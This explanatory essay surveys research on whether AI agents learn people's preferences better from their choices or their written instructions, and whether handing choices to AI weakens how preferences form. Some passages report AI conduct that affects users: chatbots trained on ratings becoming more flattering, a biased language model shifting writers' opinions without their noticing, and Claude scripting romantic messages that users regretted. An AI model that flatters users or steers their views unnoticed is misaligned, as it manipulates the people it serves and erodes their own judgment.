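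Two hard choices, or two from the six that tested the standard theory, predicted about as well as the instructions did. Easy questions reveal little about any one person because nearly everyone answers them the same way.

Claude's instructions did about as well as the choices themselves, so the information can be put into words. The result suggests that people leave out things that their choices reveal. It doesn't show that an agent could do without choices, because Claude read the subject's choices before writing the instructions. People's instructions averaged 239 characters, compared with 1,546 for Claude's. People used words such as "highest" and "chance" far more often than Claude did, while Claude more often mentioned "expected" and "value".

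Ellis and Huang also report that the two agents performed more alike when a subject's instructions resembled Claude's. This evidence is weak, because similarity explained only about 1% of the variation in the gap between the agents' performance. When they repeated the analysis with OpenAI's GPT-5.4, choices again worked better than people's instructions, but the instructions GPT-5.4 wrote worked no better than people's.

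### Why some people are harder to describe

According to expected utility theory, a person puts a number on how much she wants each prize, multiplies it by the chance of winning that prize, and picks the lottery with the highest total. Dividing every chance of winning by four therefore can't change which lottery she picks.

One of the experiment's tests used the following odds, shown here with prizes of $30 and $40:

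- $30 for certain, or an 80% chance of $40
- a 25% chance of $30, or a 20% chance of $40

The second pair is the first with every chance divided by four. Yet people often take the certain $30 in the first pair and the 20% chance of $40 in the second. This is an example of the Allais paradox.

Suppose a subject who chooses this way writes "I like to play it safe". An agent that follows this instruction will get the first pair right and the second wrong. An agent that has seen both choices can work out that she values certainty but will take a slightly riskier option when nothing is certain. Ellis and Huang suggest that such people have more complicated preferences, which are harder to put into words but still show in their choices.

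Each subject could break the theory up to four times in the first set. The results imply these average scores:

| Times she broke the theory | Predicted from instructions | Predicted from choices |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 77% | 78% |
| 2 | 69% | 73% |
| 4 | 61% | 68% |

Some of these people may have answered at random, since a random answer breaks the theory in half of the tests. That would explain why both agents' scores fall, but not why the gap between them grows from one point to seven, because random answers would pull both scores towards 50% and shrink the gap.

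The formula in the last row of the earlier table, which follows expected utility theory, did as well as Claude while describing each person with a single number for how much she dislikes risk. This helps explain why two choices are so informative, since they only have to show where she falls on that scale.

### Choosing the better agent

The agent that saw choices did better for 46% of subjects, and the agent that followed instructions did better for 28%. The two tied for the rest. Among the roughly 195 subjects without a tie, 56% had picked the agent that served them better. The true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 49% to 63%, so this result is not distinguishable from chance.

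Most people (82%) picked an agent they expected to do at least as well as the other, so their mistake was in their expectations. But the two agents gave different answers to only a quarter of the questions, or about three out of 13. The "better" agent may often have won by a single question, which nobody could be expected to foresee.

Each question had two options, so whenever the agents disagreed, one of them was right. The agent that saw choices finished three points ahead, so it must have been right in about 57% of disagreements. When Ellis and Huang gave Claude both kinds of information, it followed the instructions in 67% of these disagreements, although they were a less accurate guide than the choices. GPT-5.4 did so in 49%.

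### How often people repeat their own choices

People don't always give the same answer when they are asked the same question again, so a score of 74% is better than it sounds next to 100%. In *Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization*, Agranov and Ortoleva (2017) asked 80 students the same questions about lotteries several times. Ellis and Huang took four of the five hard pairs in their first set from this experiment.

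When the repeats were far apart and came without warning, 90% of the students changed their answer to at least one question. Between 39% and 51% switched at least once in three attempts on each hard question, compared with no more than 6% on each of the others.

These figures can be converted into the chance that a student gives the same answer twice. Someone who switches in three attempts gives one answer twice and the other once, so only one of the three possible pairs of answers matches. If a share s of students switch, then

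chance of repeating a choice = 1 − (2/3)s

The chance is about 70% on the hard questions, where s averages 46%, and about 99% on the easy ones. Ellis and Huang's agent predicted 69% of hard choices and 99% of easy ones from past choices, so it did about as well as asking the person once before. The comparison is rough because the students and the online subjects were different people, and Ellis and Huang had changed the questions slightly.

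An agent could in principle beat 70% by learning which option a person usually picks. If everyone picks their usual option with probability q, they give the same answer twice with probability q² + (1 − q)². Setting this to 0.70 makes q about 82%, which is also the best accuracy a predictor could reach. But if 40% of people always give the same answer and the other 60% choose at random, no predictor could do better than 70%. The agent's accuracy was therefore between 0 and 13 points below the best possible.

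Agranov and Ortoleva think many of the students who switched did have a preference, which was for a mixture of the options. In another part of the experiment, they warned students that each question would come three times in a row, and 71% still gave different answers. Most of those said they had done so deliberately, often to spread their risk. Of all the students, 29% gave up a small part of their winnings at least once to let a simulated coin decide.

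*Beyond Noise* (Manghi, Di Cagno and Coricelli, 2025) found the same persistent inconsistency and linked it to conflicts between prominent features of the lotteries, such as the chances of the best and worst outcomes. Difficulty could not explain it. The inconsistency also fits people who care about both features but have no fixed rate for trading one for the other. An agent that always picks the option a person is more likely to choose would serve neither group perfectly, although people without a fixed rate may not mind.

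### Choices and words beyond lotteries

In *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance*, Lai, Buçinca and colleagues (2026) asked 50 people which of two imaginary emails they would rather have an AI draft. People ranked urgency as the most important factor, but their choices depended on how much effort an email took to write, not on how urgent it was. A rule based on their rankings predicted 57.7% of 750 choices, and one based on their behaviour predicted 61.3%, or 27 more choices. People had ranked effort almost as high as urgency, so they were less wrong about themselves than the title suggests.

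Specific requests can predict people's later ratings better than general priorities do. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, studied 1,396 people from PRISM, a dataset of chatbot ratings. People who had asked for shorter answers in earlier conversations gave less weight to length in later ratings. People's rankings of broad qualities such as creativity and safety did not detectably predict that weight.

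But Chen and colleagues found that information about each person helped little. A model that treated everyone alike ranked 65.8% of pairs of replies correctly. The most useful personal information added 0.13 percentage points, while a better model of people in general added 1.11. People differed consistently in what they rewarded, but a typical participant had only six conversations, too few to measure those differences well.

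In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) brought back 530 PRISM participants after two years for a blind comparison of four chatbots. Participants preferred models trained on ratings to one that used a written profile of them, but training on a participant's own ratings was only marginally better than training on everyone's. The models trained on ratings also became more flattering, so choices can teach an AI things that people would deliberately leave out of their instructions.

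Even for risk, choices aren't always a better guide than what people say about themselves. *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity* covers 358 measures of risk preference and finds that people's self-descriptions were considerably more stable over time than their behaviour in choice tasks. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *How People Know Their Risk Preferences* adds that self-descriptions generally predict other behaviour better. Ellis and Huang used lottery choices to predict more lottery choices in the same session, a test that favours choices. To predict whether someone will quit her job to start a business, an agent might do better to ask her how she feels about risk.

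### If people made fewer choices

One reading of the lottery experiment is that AI agents would serve people worse if people made fewer choices themselves, because choices carry information that people leave out of their instructions. The experiment may understate this loss, because everyone wrote their instructions after making 13 choices, with those choices in front of them. People who had never chosen between lotteries might have had less to write.

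The other reading is that people could hand over almost all their choices to an agent. If an agent can learn as much from a person's answers to two well-chosen questions as from a set of instructions, the person could answer a hard question now and then and let the agent make the other choices. This works only if the agent already has a good idea of what people in general choose, as Claude did.

The second reading is much less convincing for careers. A person's taste for lotteries may be measurable on one scale, but a job involves pay, colleagues, hours, status and whether the work matters to her. Few people choose a career often enough to leave a record, and a choice made at 20 may be a poor guide to what they want at 40. It is also unclear what the agent should predict, since someone may take a job because the rent is due or her parents approve. An agent that correctly predicts this has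 not necessarily found what she wants. Ellis and Huang leave such cases, where people may say one thing and do another, for future research.

Votes are also hard to interpret because a voter chooses a whole bundle of policies, like the walker who always eats almonds and raisins together. Her vote doesn't show which of the policies she likes, and two votes would not be enough to tell.

For friendship, Liang (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence Clones*, offers a formal argument about matching people through AI copies of them. In the model, each person is a point with k traits, and the best match is whoever is closest. Everyone lies within a distance of 1 from the person searching, but each AI copy gets every trait slightly wrong. If the typical error per trait is σ, the combined error when two copies meet is roughly

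σ × √(2k)

With σ = 0.1 and one trait, the error is 0.14, and the copies are a useful guide. With 100 traits, the error is 1.41, more than the greatest possible distance between the searcher and anyone else. Two copies may then seem perfectly matched mostly because of lucky errors. Liang proves that with enough traits, meeting two people and picking the better match beats an AI search through any number of candidates.

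The proof assumes that the error per trait stays the same as traits are added, so an AI that learned more about each person could do better. It also assumes that people judge perfectly how well they match someone they have met, but it can take a person a year to find out that she doesn't like a friend.

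## Which choices people hand over to AI

An AI agent that picked someone's friends or career would affect her far more than one that picked her lotteries, but only if she let it make those choices. The most direct evidence of what people ask an AI to decide comes from their conversations with one. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied about 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025.

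### A week of conversations with Claude

To protect users' privacy, AI models did the reading. One model removed conversations that had no bearing on the question, such as purely technical help with code. Another, Claude Opus 4.5, rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe in three categories. In its summary of the study, Anthropic illustrates them with a person deciding whether to quit a job:

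- **Distorted beliefs:** Claude gives her wrong ideas about which other jobs would suit her.
- **Distorted value judgments:** She starts to put titles and pay ahead of creative work, which she actually cares about more.
- **Distorted actions:** Claude writes a cover letter that leaves out her real reasons for applying, and she sends it unchanged.

A transcript rarely shows what a person values or what she did next, so the ratings measure only the potential for distortion.

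| Potential distortion | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgments | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Actions | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

A mild rating for actions means someone asked a question like "should I send this now?" but kept control of the decision. At the moderate and severe levels, users regularly handed over significant decisions. The moderate and severe rates add up to about 1 in 110 conversations for actions and 1 in 190 for value judgments.

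These rates are low partly because people mostly use Claude for other things. About 40% of the conversations involved software development. Among conversations about relationships and lifestyle, about 8% had moderate or severe potential in at least one category. The rates are also shares of conversations, not of people, so they could reflect a few users who ask about everything or many who ask once.

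The study also leaves out many of the choices that shopping agents make, because it counted only actions that involve a person's values. If a user let Claude pick her hiking boots, the conversation would probably be rated "none".

The decisions people did hand over were most often about personal relationships, followed by careers. Some people asked Claude what to say to a romantic interest, over 50 to 100 or more exchanges. Claude supplied the exact words, the emojis and instructions to wait three or four hours before replying. Users generally asked for such help and accepted it with little resistance.

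The ratings are approximate. More than 95% of them fell within one level of a human's rating, but the scale had only four levels, so a conversation that a human rated "moderate" could be rated "mild" or "severe" and still count as within one level. The ratings also cover only one company's chatbot, and one of that company's models produced them.

### Messages that people regretted sending

Sharma and colleagues also found signs of actual distortion, of beliefs in 0.048% of conversations (about 720) and of actions in 0.018% (about 270).

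In one group of roughly 50 cases, people sent romantic interests, relatives or former partners messages that Claude had written or coached them to write, and often regretted it immediately. The summary of these cases includes the phrases "it wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition". These may not be any user's own words, because an AI model wrote the summary and was told to illustrate what people said without quoting them exactly.

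A woman who says "it wasn't me" may have known beforehand how she wanted to speak to her partner, and realized too late that the message didn't sound like that at all. But many of these messages ended in rejection, blocking or a worse argument, and people often disown decisions that turn out badly. If her partner had replied warmly, she might have accepted the same message as her own.

The researchers found no actually distorted value judgments in this sample, but they warn against concluding that there were none. Their method catches a case only if the user recognises the problem and says so in the same conversation. A user might regret a judgment without telling Claude, or take years to notice that it wasn't their own.

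They do report signs of distorted value judgments in a separate sample of conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down. Users rated the conversations with these signs less favourably than average. Because people tend to rate conversations that stand out, the sample can't show how common such cases are.

A value judgment counts as distorted only if it conflicts with values the person already holds, which Sharma and colleagues say each person must discover for herself. Suppose someone has never thought about how much a partner should forgive, asks Claude, and adopts its answer. She may have had no earlier view that it could conflict with, and may have no reason to regret it later. If delegation stops people from forming their own preferences, there might be many cases like this, and researchers who look for regret would miss them.

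### What people say they want to keep

People may also keep some choices for themselves, and these never appear in their conversations with an AI. In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026) asked 289 US adults about 45 imaginary tasks in nine areas of life, from travel booking to emotional support. Each person saw one task from each area and said how much of it they would want an AI to do, assuming the AI could do all of it.

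People chose "the entire amount" in 15% of answers, "none" in 16%, and something in between in the rest. They were most willing to hand over all of a task in communication (25%) and travel (21%), and least willing in mental health and emotional support (10%), where 32% wanted no AI involvement. In personal finance, 17% wanted the AI to do everything and 19% wanted it to do nothing, so an average would hide the disagreement.

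Some Claude users came to regret letting an AI write messages for them. This is consistent with the survey if its respondents were thinking of routine messages rather than a letter to a former partner. The survey did not have them send any messages, so they could not find out whether they would regret it.

Wheeler and colleagues asked how worried people would be that life would become less exciting or fulfilling if an AI could do a given task. Those who worried more wanted to delegate less, even after the researchers accounted for the area of life and for other attitudes. But the link was small. Each extra point of worry went with a drop of 0.08 on the five-point delegation scale, compared with a rise of 0.47 for each extra point of trust in the AI. Whether people thought a task affected their long-term well-being or identity made no detectable difference to how much they wanted to delegate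 once the researchers accounted for the other factors. These results give little reason to expect that people will hold back the choices that shape who they are.

The researchers also describe a wish for "bounded autonomy", where the AI does much of the work and the person keeps the final say. One participant wanted it to find appointment times but "ask for my approval before confirming any appointment". Participants explicitly asked for approval, review or similar control in only 8.8% of the 2,156 written answers that the researchers could classify. But the question was about how the AI should do the task, and many people may have wanted the final say without mentioning it, so it's hard to tell how common the wish is.

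All of the participants had used AI before, and 62% had a positive view of it, so other adults might want to delegate less.

### An adviser or a delegate

Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026), in *Choose Your Agent*, let people try different kinds of AI help before saying which they preferred. In groups of three, 243 participants traded coloured chips that were worth different amounts to each player. They played three games, each with one kind of help that they could use or ignore:

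- An adviser suggested a move, which the player could accept or change.
- A coach commented on a move that the player had already planned.
- A delegate made the move itself, and the player couldn't stop it.

When asked which they would use if they played again, 44% of participants chose the adviser, 19% the delegate and 15% the coach, and 21% wanted none of them. One participant liked the adviser because "I still have full control", and another chose the delegate because "I prefer that someone else make the decision".

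Groups seemed to do better with the delegate. In an earlier experiment, groups without AI had achieved about 54% of the greatest possible gain from trading. Access to the delegate added 8 percentage points, compared with less than 1 for the adviser and about 3 for the coach. But even if the delegate had no effect, a difference as large as its 8 points would arise about 10% of the time, after correcting for multiple comparisons.

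Zhu and colleagues argue that players with the adviser spoiled its good suggestions by changing or ignoring them. Their figures only partly support this. Accepted offers that players made with AI help created almost the same value with the adviser (3.20) as with the delegate (3.29), and were about as common. Most of the difference between the adviser and delegate games came from offers that players wrote without help, which created 2.68 in the adviser games and 3.11 in the delegate games. The adviser also took over 10 seconds of each 60-second turn, leaving players less time to consider its suggestions.

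In this game, the experimenters told the players what each chip was worth to them, so the players had nothing to learn about their own wants by trading and missed no such learning by letting the delegate trade for them. The adviser's popularity may be more relevant to shopping, where people often do have something to learn about what they want.

### Letting an agent buy things

Whether an AI agent makes a choice for a shopper depends on which part of the purchase she leaves to it. If she picks a pair of boots and tells the agent to pay, she has made the choice. If the agent offers five pairs, she still compares them, but the agent has chosen which ones. If it proposes one pair and asks for approval, she only has to decide whether that pair is acceptable. If it buys a pair she hasn't seen, she has given up the choice completely.

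Surveys from late 2026 suggest that few Americans want to go that far. The consulting firm Accenture surveyed 4,048 US consumers in August and September, as reported in ConsumerAffairs' *Nearly 3 in 10 shoppers trust AI more than themselves*. The marketing technology company Zeta surveyed 2,000 US adults who already use AI for shopping, according to The Paypers' *Zeta survey on AI holiday shopping*. PYMNTS's *Holiday Retail's AI Test Starts With Who Gets to Hit Buy* gives another figure, from October.

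| What people would let an agent do | Share | Survey |
|---|---|---|
| Make purchases independently | 8% | Accenture |
| Buy gifts within a budget, without review | 9% | Zeta |
| Decide what to buy | 22% | Accenture |
| Shop and buy for them | 24% | PYMNTS |
| Buy gifts if they approve each purchase | 50% | Zeta |
| Complete tasks on their behalf | 58% | Accenture |

The gap between 8% and 22% in the Accenture survey suggests that some people would let an agent decide what to buy but not let it buy on its own. Part of their reluctance may be about money. In the Zeta survey, 77% would not give an agent their card details and address. But a shopper who controls the payment and approves whatever the agent suggests has still handed over most of the choice.

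The Zeta survey doesn't separate people who would approve a single suggestion from those who would pick from several. But most people who shop with AI still seem to do a lot of the choosing themselves. In that survey, 88% used it to compare products, prices or reviews, and 94% checked its information elsewhere at least sometimes. The Business Times' *Who picked this gift?* describes agents that ask for a budget and the recipient's age and tastes, then build a shortlist.

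Estimates of how many people use AI for shopping vary widely. The same article reports a Goldman Sachs survey in which 58% of Americans said they would use AI tools for holiday shopping, up from 51% in 2025. But *Tech companies want AI to shop for you* (Sataua, 2026) reports a Bank of America survey in which 72% did not plan to. A person can be willing to use a tool without planning to. The Bank of America respondents were also wary of using AI for gifts, partly because they wanted to keep them personal. *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test* (Wahba, 2026) reports that 54% of adults had used AI for at least one shopping task, while 23% trusted it to handle transactions.

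These figures are people's reports of what they had done or would do, not counts of purchases that agents made on their own, and several come from companies that sell services to retailers. The booking figures are no more reliable, since the 21% who said they would hand over all of a travel task were asked about an imaginary one.

### Whether preferences become less settled over time

None of these studies followed people over time to see whether their preferences became less settled as they delegated more. Sharma and colleagues examined each conversation separately, Wheeler and colleagues surveyed each person once, and Zhu and colleagues studied each group for about an hour. The laboratory experiments on choices made by someone else were also too short to show the effects of years of delegation.

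The longest record on this topic is a sample of more than 500,000 conversations that Claude users rated. The share with moderate or severe potential for distortion rose between late 2024 and late 2025, but the researchers could not tell whether the same people were handing over more decisions or different people had started rating conversations. Users might also have become more comfortable asking an AI about personal matters.

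Sharma and colleagues cite two longer randomised trials, which measured how sustained AI use affected psychological health and well-being. Neither found a clear long-term benefit. A person could lose track of which music or clothes she liked without any change in her well-being, so these trials could have missed that effect.

A direct test would measure people's preferences, then let an agent choose for a randomly assigned group and have the rest choose for themselves. Months later, the researchers would check whose preferences had stayed consistent, both across different ways of asking and in choices between new products. Without random assignment, the people who delegated most might have the least settled preferences simply because they never cared much about those choices.

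## Would delegation leave less to learn from?

Until researchers run such an experiment, the worry about delegation rests on an argument assembled from evidence about other things:

1. People form many of their preferences by choosing and by trying things.
2. Delegation removes the choosing and narrows the trying.
3. Nothing else forms preferences as well.
4. People who delegate widely will therefore hold fewer settled preferences, and any system that learns from people will have less to learn.

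The evidence for step 1 is uneven. Choosing something makes people like it a little more, but the shift often fades within a week. There is better evidence that trying things makes preferences consistent. If those were the only effects, most of the harm from delegation would come from people never trying things. Choosing would matter more if it also trained people to work out what they want.

### Choosing as practice

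*Brave New Nudge*, a Cosmos Institute essay on AI and freedom, quotes John Stuart Mill's claim in *On Liberty* that judgment and even moral preference "are exercised only in making a choice". Mill compared these powers to muscles and wrote that someone who merely follows custom "gains no practice either in discerning or in desiring what is best".

Mill's claim is about the ability to work out what one wants, and it makes the argument much stronger. A woman whose agent has bought her boots for ten years knows little about boots, but if she is still good at working out what she wants, an afternoon in a shop would teach her most of what she missed. If Mill is right, she may also have lost some of that ability.

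Cosmos Institute uses Mill to argue against the legal scholar Cass Sunstein. Sunstein's paper "Liberal AI" describes "Choice Engines" that correct for people's biases and gaps in knowledge while leaving every option open. He thinks this can respect freedom, because anyone can refuse the recommendation. Cosmos Institute replies that relying on the engine works like a ratchet. The more often it beats a person's own judgment, the more sense it makes for her to defer, which gives her less practice at choosing.

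The ratchet is in tension with step 4, because if delegation leaves an agent less to learn from, its recommendations should get worse and deferring to it should make less sense. The ratchet continues only if her judgment declines faster than the agent's, or if she can no longer tell a good recommendation from a bad one.

Most of the evidence for Mill's view comes from tasks with right answers. In a 2025 study by Bastani and colleagues that the essay cites, high-school students who used ChatGPT scored 48% higher on practice work and 17% lower on exams taken without it. But Fudenberg and Levine (2026) point out in *Taking the Easy Way Out* that the same study found a well-designed AI tutor could improve exam results. Knowing what one likes resembles mathematics in some ways, since a person can get better at noticing what bothers her about a boot, but the rest of it has no equivalent of an exam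 score.

### Values that arrive unnoticed

Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez (2025), in *Autonomy by Design*, raise a similar concern about particular fields of skill, such as medicine and finance. They argue that a person governs herself in such a field only if she is competent at it and forms her own values within it. AI can erode both. They cite, for example, a finding that auditors who had mainly worked with audit software were worse at audit tasks than others with similar experience.

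On values, they cite a 2023 experiment by Jakesch and colleagues. People wrote about whether social media is good for society, with help from a language model that favoured one side. They tended to argue for that side, and leaned towards it when researchers later asked their opinion. Only 10% of those who agreed with the model noticed its bias, compared with 30% of those who disagreed.

These people still ended up with an opinion, but the model had helped supply it. If such an opinion lasted, it could pass all four tests of a settled preference. Delegation might therefore leave plenty of settled preferences to learn from, some of which came from AI systems. The experiment doesn't show how long the new opinions lasted, and Buijsman and colleagues hypothesize, but don't show, that such shifts build up gradually.

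They propose that a change in someone's values is authentic only if she could, in principle, become aware of it. That seems a reasonable minimum, but it applies to other influences as well as AI. Children pick up their parents' taste in food without noticing, and most never examine it later.

### Living with what the agent picked

Someone whose agent orders lunch still eats it, so she can still find out whether she likes it. The agent could also occasionally order things she would never choose herself. A man who has avoided celeriac for twenty years might learn more from one celeriac soup ordered by his agent than from another twenty years of choosing for himself. When a computer picked holidays for people at random, their liking for those holidays did not detectably rise, but they could still have gone on them and enjoyed them.

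This reply works well for how much a person likes what she gets, but less well for what she gives up to get it. Suppose an agent buys a hiker a light pair of boots for $160 instead of a heavier pair for $120. She may never hear of the heavier pair. After a month she knows she likes the boots, but not whether the lower weight was worth the extra $40 to her.

Delegation would therefore do the most damage where the pricing experiments found preferences weakest, in how people trade off one desirable quality against another. An agent could help by showing the hiker its second choice and the price difference, which would take her a little time.

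How many different things she tries also depends on how the developer trains the agent. If the developer rewards the agent whenever she keeps a purchase, it will probably buy things much like those she kept before.

### Small choices and the temptation to hand over large ones

Delegating small choices may free attention for larger ones. Someone who never compares phone contracts has more time to think about whether to move to another city. Buijsman and colleagues accept a version of this, arguing that a programmer who can no longer write code alone may have lost nothing important if she writes better code with AI, much as calculators have weakened mental arithmetic without much harm. They worry more about changes in values, which are harder to notice and reverse than the loss of a skill.

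Mill's view is less reassuring. If judgment is a general ability, like physical fitness, people who stop making small choices will get worse at large ones. But if judgment is specific to each field, someone can forget how to choose socks and still be able to choose a career. We can't tell from the studies of exams and audits which is true. Some Claude users also already delegate large choices, including decisions about partners and jobs.

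A person who sees the danger could simply choose for herself. Fudenberg and Levine model why the mere availability of AI might make this harder. Their model is about a junior researcher's skills, so it is only an analogy for tastes. She can do a short-term project, which pays 1 now if it succeeds, or a long-term project, which pays more later. Working alone makes her skilled. Using AI raises her chance of success today but leaves her unskilled. Passing up an immediate payoff also takes self-control, which costs her

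α(τ − r)²

Here τ is the best immediate payoff she could expect, r is the immediate payoff she can expect from the option she picks, and α is how hard she finds self-control. Suppose she succeeds 50% of the time alone and 90% of the time with AI, success in the long-term project is worth 1.5 in today's terms, and α is 0.6. If she works alone, her payoffs are:

| | Short-term project | Long-term project |
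|---|---|---|
| No AI exists | 0.50 | 0.75 − 0.6 × 0.5² = 0.60 |
| AI exists, but she doesn't use it | 0.50 − 0.6 × 0.4² = 0.40 | 0.75 − 0.6 × 0.9² = 0.26 |

She does the long-term project without AI but switches to the short-term one when AI is available, even if she is patient enough to keep working alone for the sake of her skills. With these numbers, that means valuing the next period at least 83% as much as this one. Her payoff today then falls from 0.60 to 0.40 because AI is available, even though she never uses it. If α were zero, having the extra option couldn't hurt her.

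Something similar might happen to a person who enjoys browsing for music but now has an agent one tap away. The hour of browsing is the same as before, but continuing takes more self-control. The model also allows the opposite result, so it gives no general reason to expect people to learn less. AI adds a temptation to being unskilled, which can push a researcher to learn when she would otherwise have stayed unskilled.

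### If the preferences were arbitrary anyway

A student whose price for wine depends on her social security number may lose little if an agent sets the price instead. But her preference for the rare wine over the average one was not arbitrary. Some arbitrary choices also come to matter a great deal. A boy who takes up the cello because the school has run out of violins may love it by the age of forty, and he would then have something to lose even though he started by chance.

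Another drawback of delegation appears only across many people. If a million hikers each choose boots partly by accident, they end up with varied tastes, and bootmakers can learn from the variety. If they all use the same agent, the same accidents may shape all their choices. Kanwal and Tran cite evidence that recommender systems make people's consumption more alike without making them more satisfied. They also cite a finding that generative AI improves individual creative work while making the work as a whole less diverse.

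Cosmos Institute draws a related point from the economist Friedrich Hayek. On its reading, people produce the knowledge that markets use by making decisions under uncertainty and living with the consequences, so that knowledge doesn't exist beforehand for someone to collect. An AI system that takes over those decisions can't collect what people would have learned by making them.

### Preferences built from reasons

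Step 3 is the most doubtful part of the argument, because people also learn what matters from parents, friends, books and arguments. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that people construct preferences from their values and reasons, and that social norms shape them too. They suggest modelling a decision in three stages:

1. **Evaluate.** The boot buyer judges each pair separately for comfort, durability and price.
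2. **Commensurate.** She weighs these judgments against each other to rank the boots, which may leave some pairs unranked.
3. **Decide.** She picks a pair on the basis of that ranking.

If this is right, she doesn't need a settled preference about boots as long as she has settled values about comfort and thrift. An agent that understood those values could work out what she would want from a boot that nobody has made yet. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think language models may already have a rough grasp of many such values, because they learn how people use words like "helpful".

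Values of this kind could well survive years of delegation. The second stage is more vulnerable, because a person can care about comfort and thrift all her life without deciding how much comfort is worth $40, and an agent would make that decision for her. Some trade-offs may have no answer until she makes them. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe someone who must choose between staying in a democracy at severe risk of poverty and moving to a country with material security but no political freedom. An agent that chooses for her has to rank the two options, and she may not have a ranking for it to follow.

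So step 3 seems too strong for values but about right for trade-offs. Talking about trade-offs might keep people in practice, but the experiments with swapped photographs showed how easily people can explain choices they never made. Making some real choices is probably better practice.

Buijsman and colleagues suggest ways to arrange this. People in high-stakes jobs could regularly do the task without AI, as pilots do in training. Designers could add "positive friction", small obstacles that slow users down so that they reflect, though Buijsman and colleagues say this needs more testing. People and AI could also work separately. In a Swedish study of breast cancer screening, a radiologist and an AI system checked for cancer independently, and a warning from either sent the patient for more tests. A shopper could do something similar by naming her favourite before seeing the agent's pick.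 If an agent can learn as much from the answers to two well-chosen questions as from a page of instructions, as happened with lotteries, the practice needn't take long.

### Old records and other people's choices

Even if people stopped forming new preferences, AI systems would still have records of their old ones, which would be useful for a while. If one in ten of a person's tastes changed each year, and none changed back, a record made today would still be right about 59% of them after five years and 35% after ten. It would also not cover products that did not exist when she made her choices.

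Changes in preference are easier for an agent to handle when they come from new information. If a hiker learns that stiff soles give her blisters, the agent can ask what she would have wanted had she known. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues contrast this with genuine changes of value, as when someone practises an art to appreciate it better or takes up a new way of life. That person's later preferences are no better informed than the earlier ones, so an agent can't work them out by adding facts to the old record.

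AI systems can also learn from people who still choose for themselves. In the lottery experiment, most of the agents' accuracy came from knowing what people in general choose. One person's delegation therefore barely reduces what such a system can learn, as long as enough people like her keep choosing. But each of those people has the same reason to delegate, because she gets all the convenience while any damage to the shared record of choices affects everyone.

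A good enough AI might predict what people would choose without asking them. Its developers would still have to check its predictions against the answers of people who had formed their own views, and keep checking as people changed. If people had formed their views on the AI's advice, their agreement with it would prove very little.

### An illustration: two people and a year of music

Ana and Ben are invented, and so are their results. They start the year with the same vague liking for guitar music. Ana spends an hour a week browsing, samples unfamiliar tracks and saves the ones she likes. Ben tells an agent to play something and skips only what he can't stand. At the end of the year, a researcher applies the four tests:

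| Test | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Does it hold across ways of asking? | Probably, for which tracks she likes better | Probably, for tracks he has listened to properly |
| Does it last? | Probably, where it comes from repeated listening | Probably, but it may drift if the agent changes what it plays |
| Does he or she recognise it? | Yes, and she can say what she turned down | Yes, but perhaps in the agent's words |
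| Does it predict new choices? | Fairly well for the kinds of music she has explored | Well for what he would leave playing, less well for what he would look for |

Ben does better than the argument predicts, because he has heard a great deal of music and may know what he likes as well as Ana does. But his listening history is much less informative than hers. He may let a track play to the end because he loves it or because he is busy washing up, while Ana's saves and rejections show comparisons she made herself. Step 4 conflates a claim about preferences with a claim about records, since people could have settled preferences that their records no longer show.

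Small changes could reverse the result. If Ben's agent sometimes played two unfamiliar tracks and asked which one to keep, it would learn more about him, and he might discover styles Ana never tries. She may also stop exploring once she has found enough music she likes, as many people did in the experiment with imaginary fruits.

### Learning without a right answer

Ben may have no taste yet for much of the music his agent could play. *Learning values, or defining them?* argues more generally that researchers have no satisfactory definition of people's true values, so it is misleading to treat a learning procedure as a way of getting closer to them. Researchers should instead ask whether the procedure is a good definition of human values. On this view, an agent that concludes from Ben's skips that he likes quiet piano music has partly decided what counts as his taste.

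*Value learning in the absence of ground truth*, a 2024 essay, reviews methods that don't assume a fixed set of values. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew proposes that a person should weigh the judgments of her past, present and future selves. The essay illustrates this with someone deciding how much of her income to save for retirement:

| Whose judgment | Save 15% | Save 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Past self | 3 | 7 |
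| Present self | 6 | 9 |
| Future self | 10 | 4 |
| Average with equal weights | 6.3 | 6.7 |
| Half the weight on the future self | 7.25 | 6.0 |

If all her selves get equal weight, she should save 10%, but if her future self gets half the weight, she should save 15%. Pettigrew gives more weight to a past self that made sacrifices for her present self, and to a future self that will share more of her beliefs and hopes. This raises a problem if an agent helps to form the future self, because changing what she will want also changes the preferences that are weighed in her decision now.

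Louis Narens and Brian Skyrms look at disagreements between people. Alice and Bob both want the last cookie, but they have no common unit for how much each wants it. Suppose Alice thinks it matters twice as much to her as to Bob, while Bob thinks it matters half as much to her as to him. They take turns making concessions until they agree on a ratio. If they agree on 1.5, Alice gets the cookie, and if they agree on 0.8, Bob does. No correct ratio existed beforehand, so the result depends on who concedes more.

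In Abram Demski's proposal, AI systems judge each other's standards of good behaviour in repeated rounds until another round changes nothing. People start the process by ranking possible actions and can continue it if their values change.

These methods can work without a true set of values, but they still need information from people. Pettigrew's method needs each self's valuation, Narens and Skyrms's needs Alice and Bob to say what the cookie is worth to them, and Demski's needs the first ranking. If delegation leaves people with little to say about what they want, these methods will work less well too.

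### Who decides which changes are good?

Kanwal and Tran would judge AI systems by how they affect the forming of preferences, an approach they call Constructive Alignment. They distinguish four layers of preference, which are short-term wants, practical goals, identity and broad values. An AI's actions can change any of these layers, and so can the way its designers present choices. Kanwal and Tran would let an AI pursue a person's well-being only within limits:

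- It should not create too much conflict between the layers, for instance by feeding a craving that undermines a long-term commitment.
- At the end of the period, the person should not reject the path she took.
- It should not shift her preferences too far or too fast.
- It should not increase the factual errors that her preferences depend on.
- When it is unsure what she wants, it should keep her future options open.

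For the third limit, they compare her expected preferences under the AI with those under some baseline and add up the gaps over time:

total influence = Σ d(preference with the AI, preference under the baseline)

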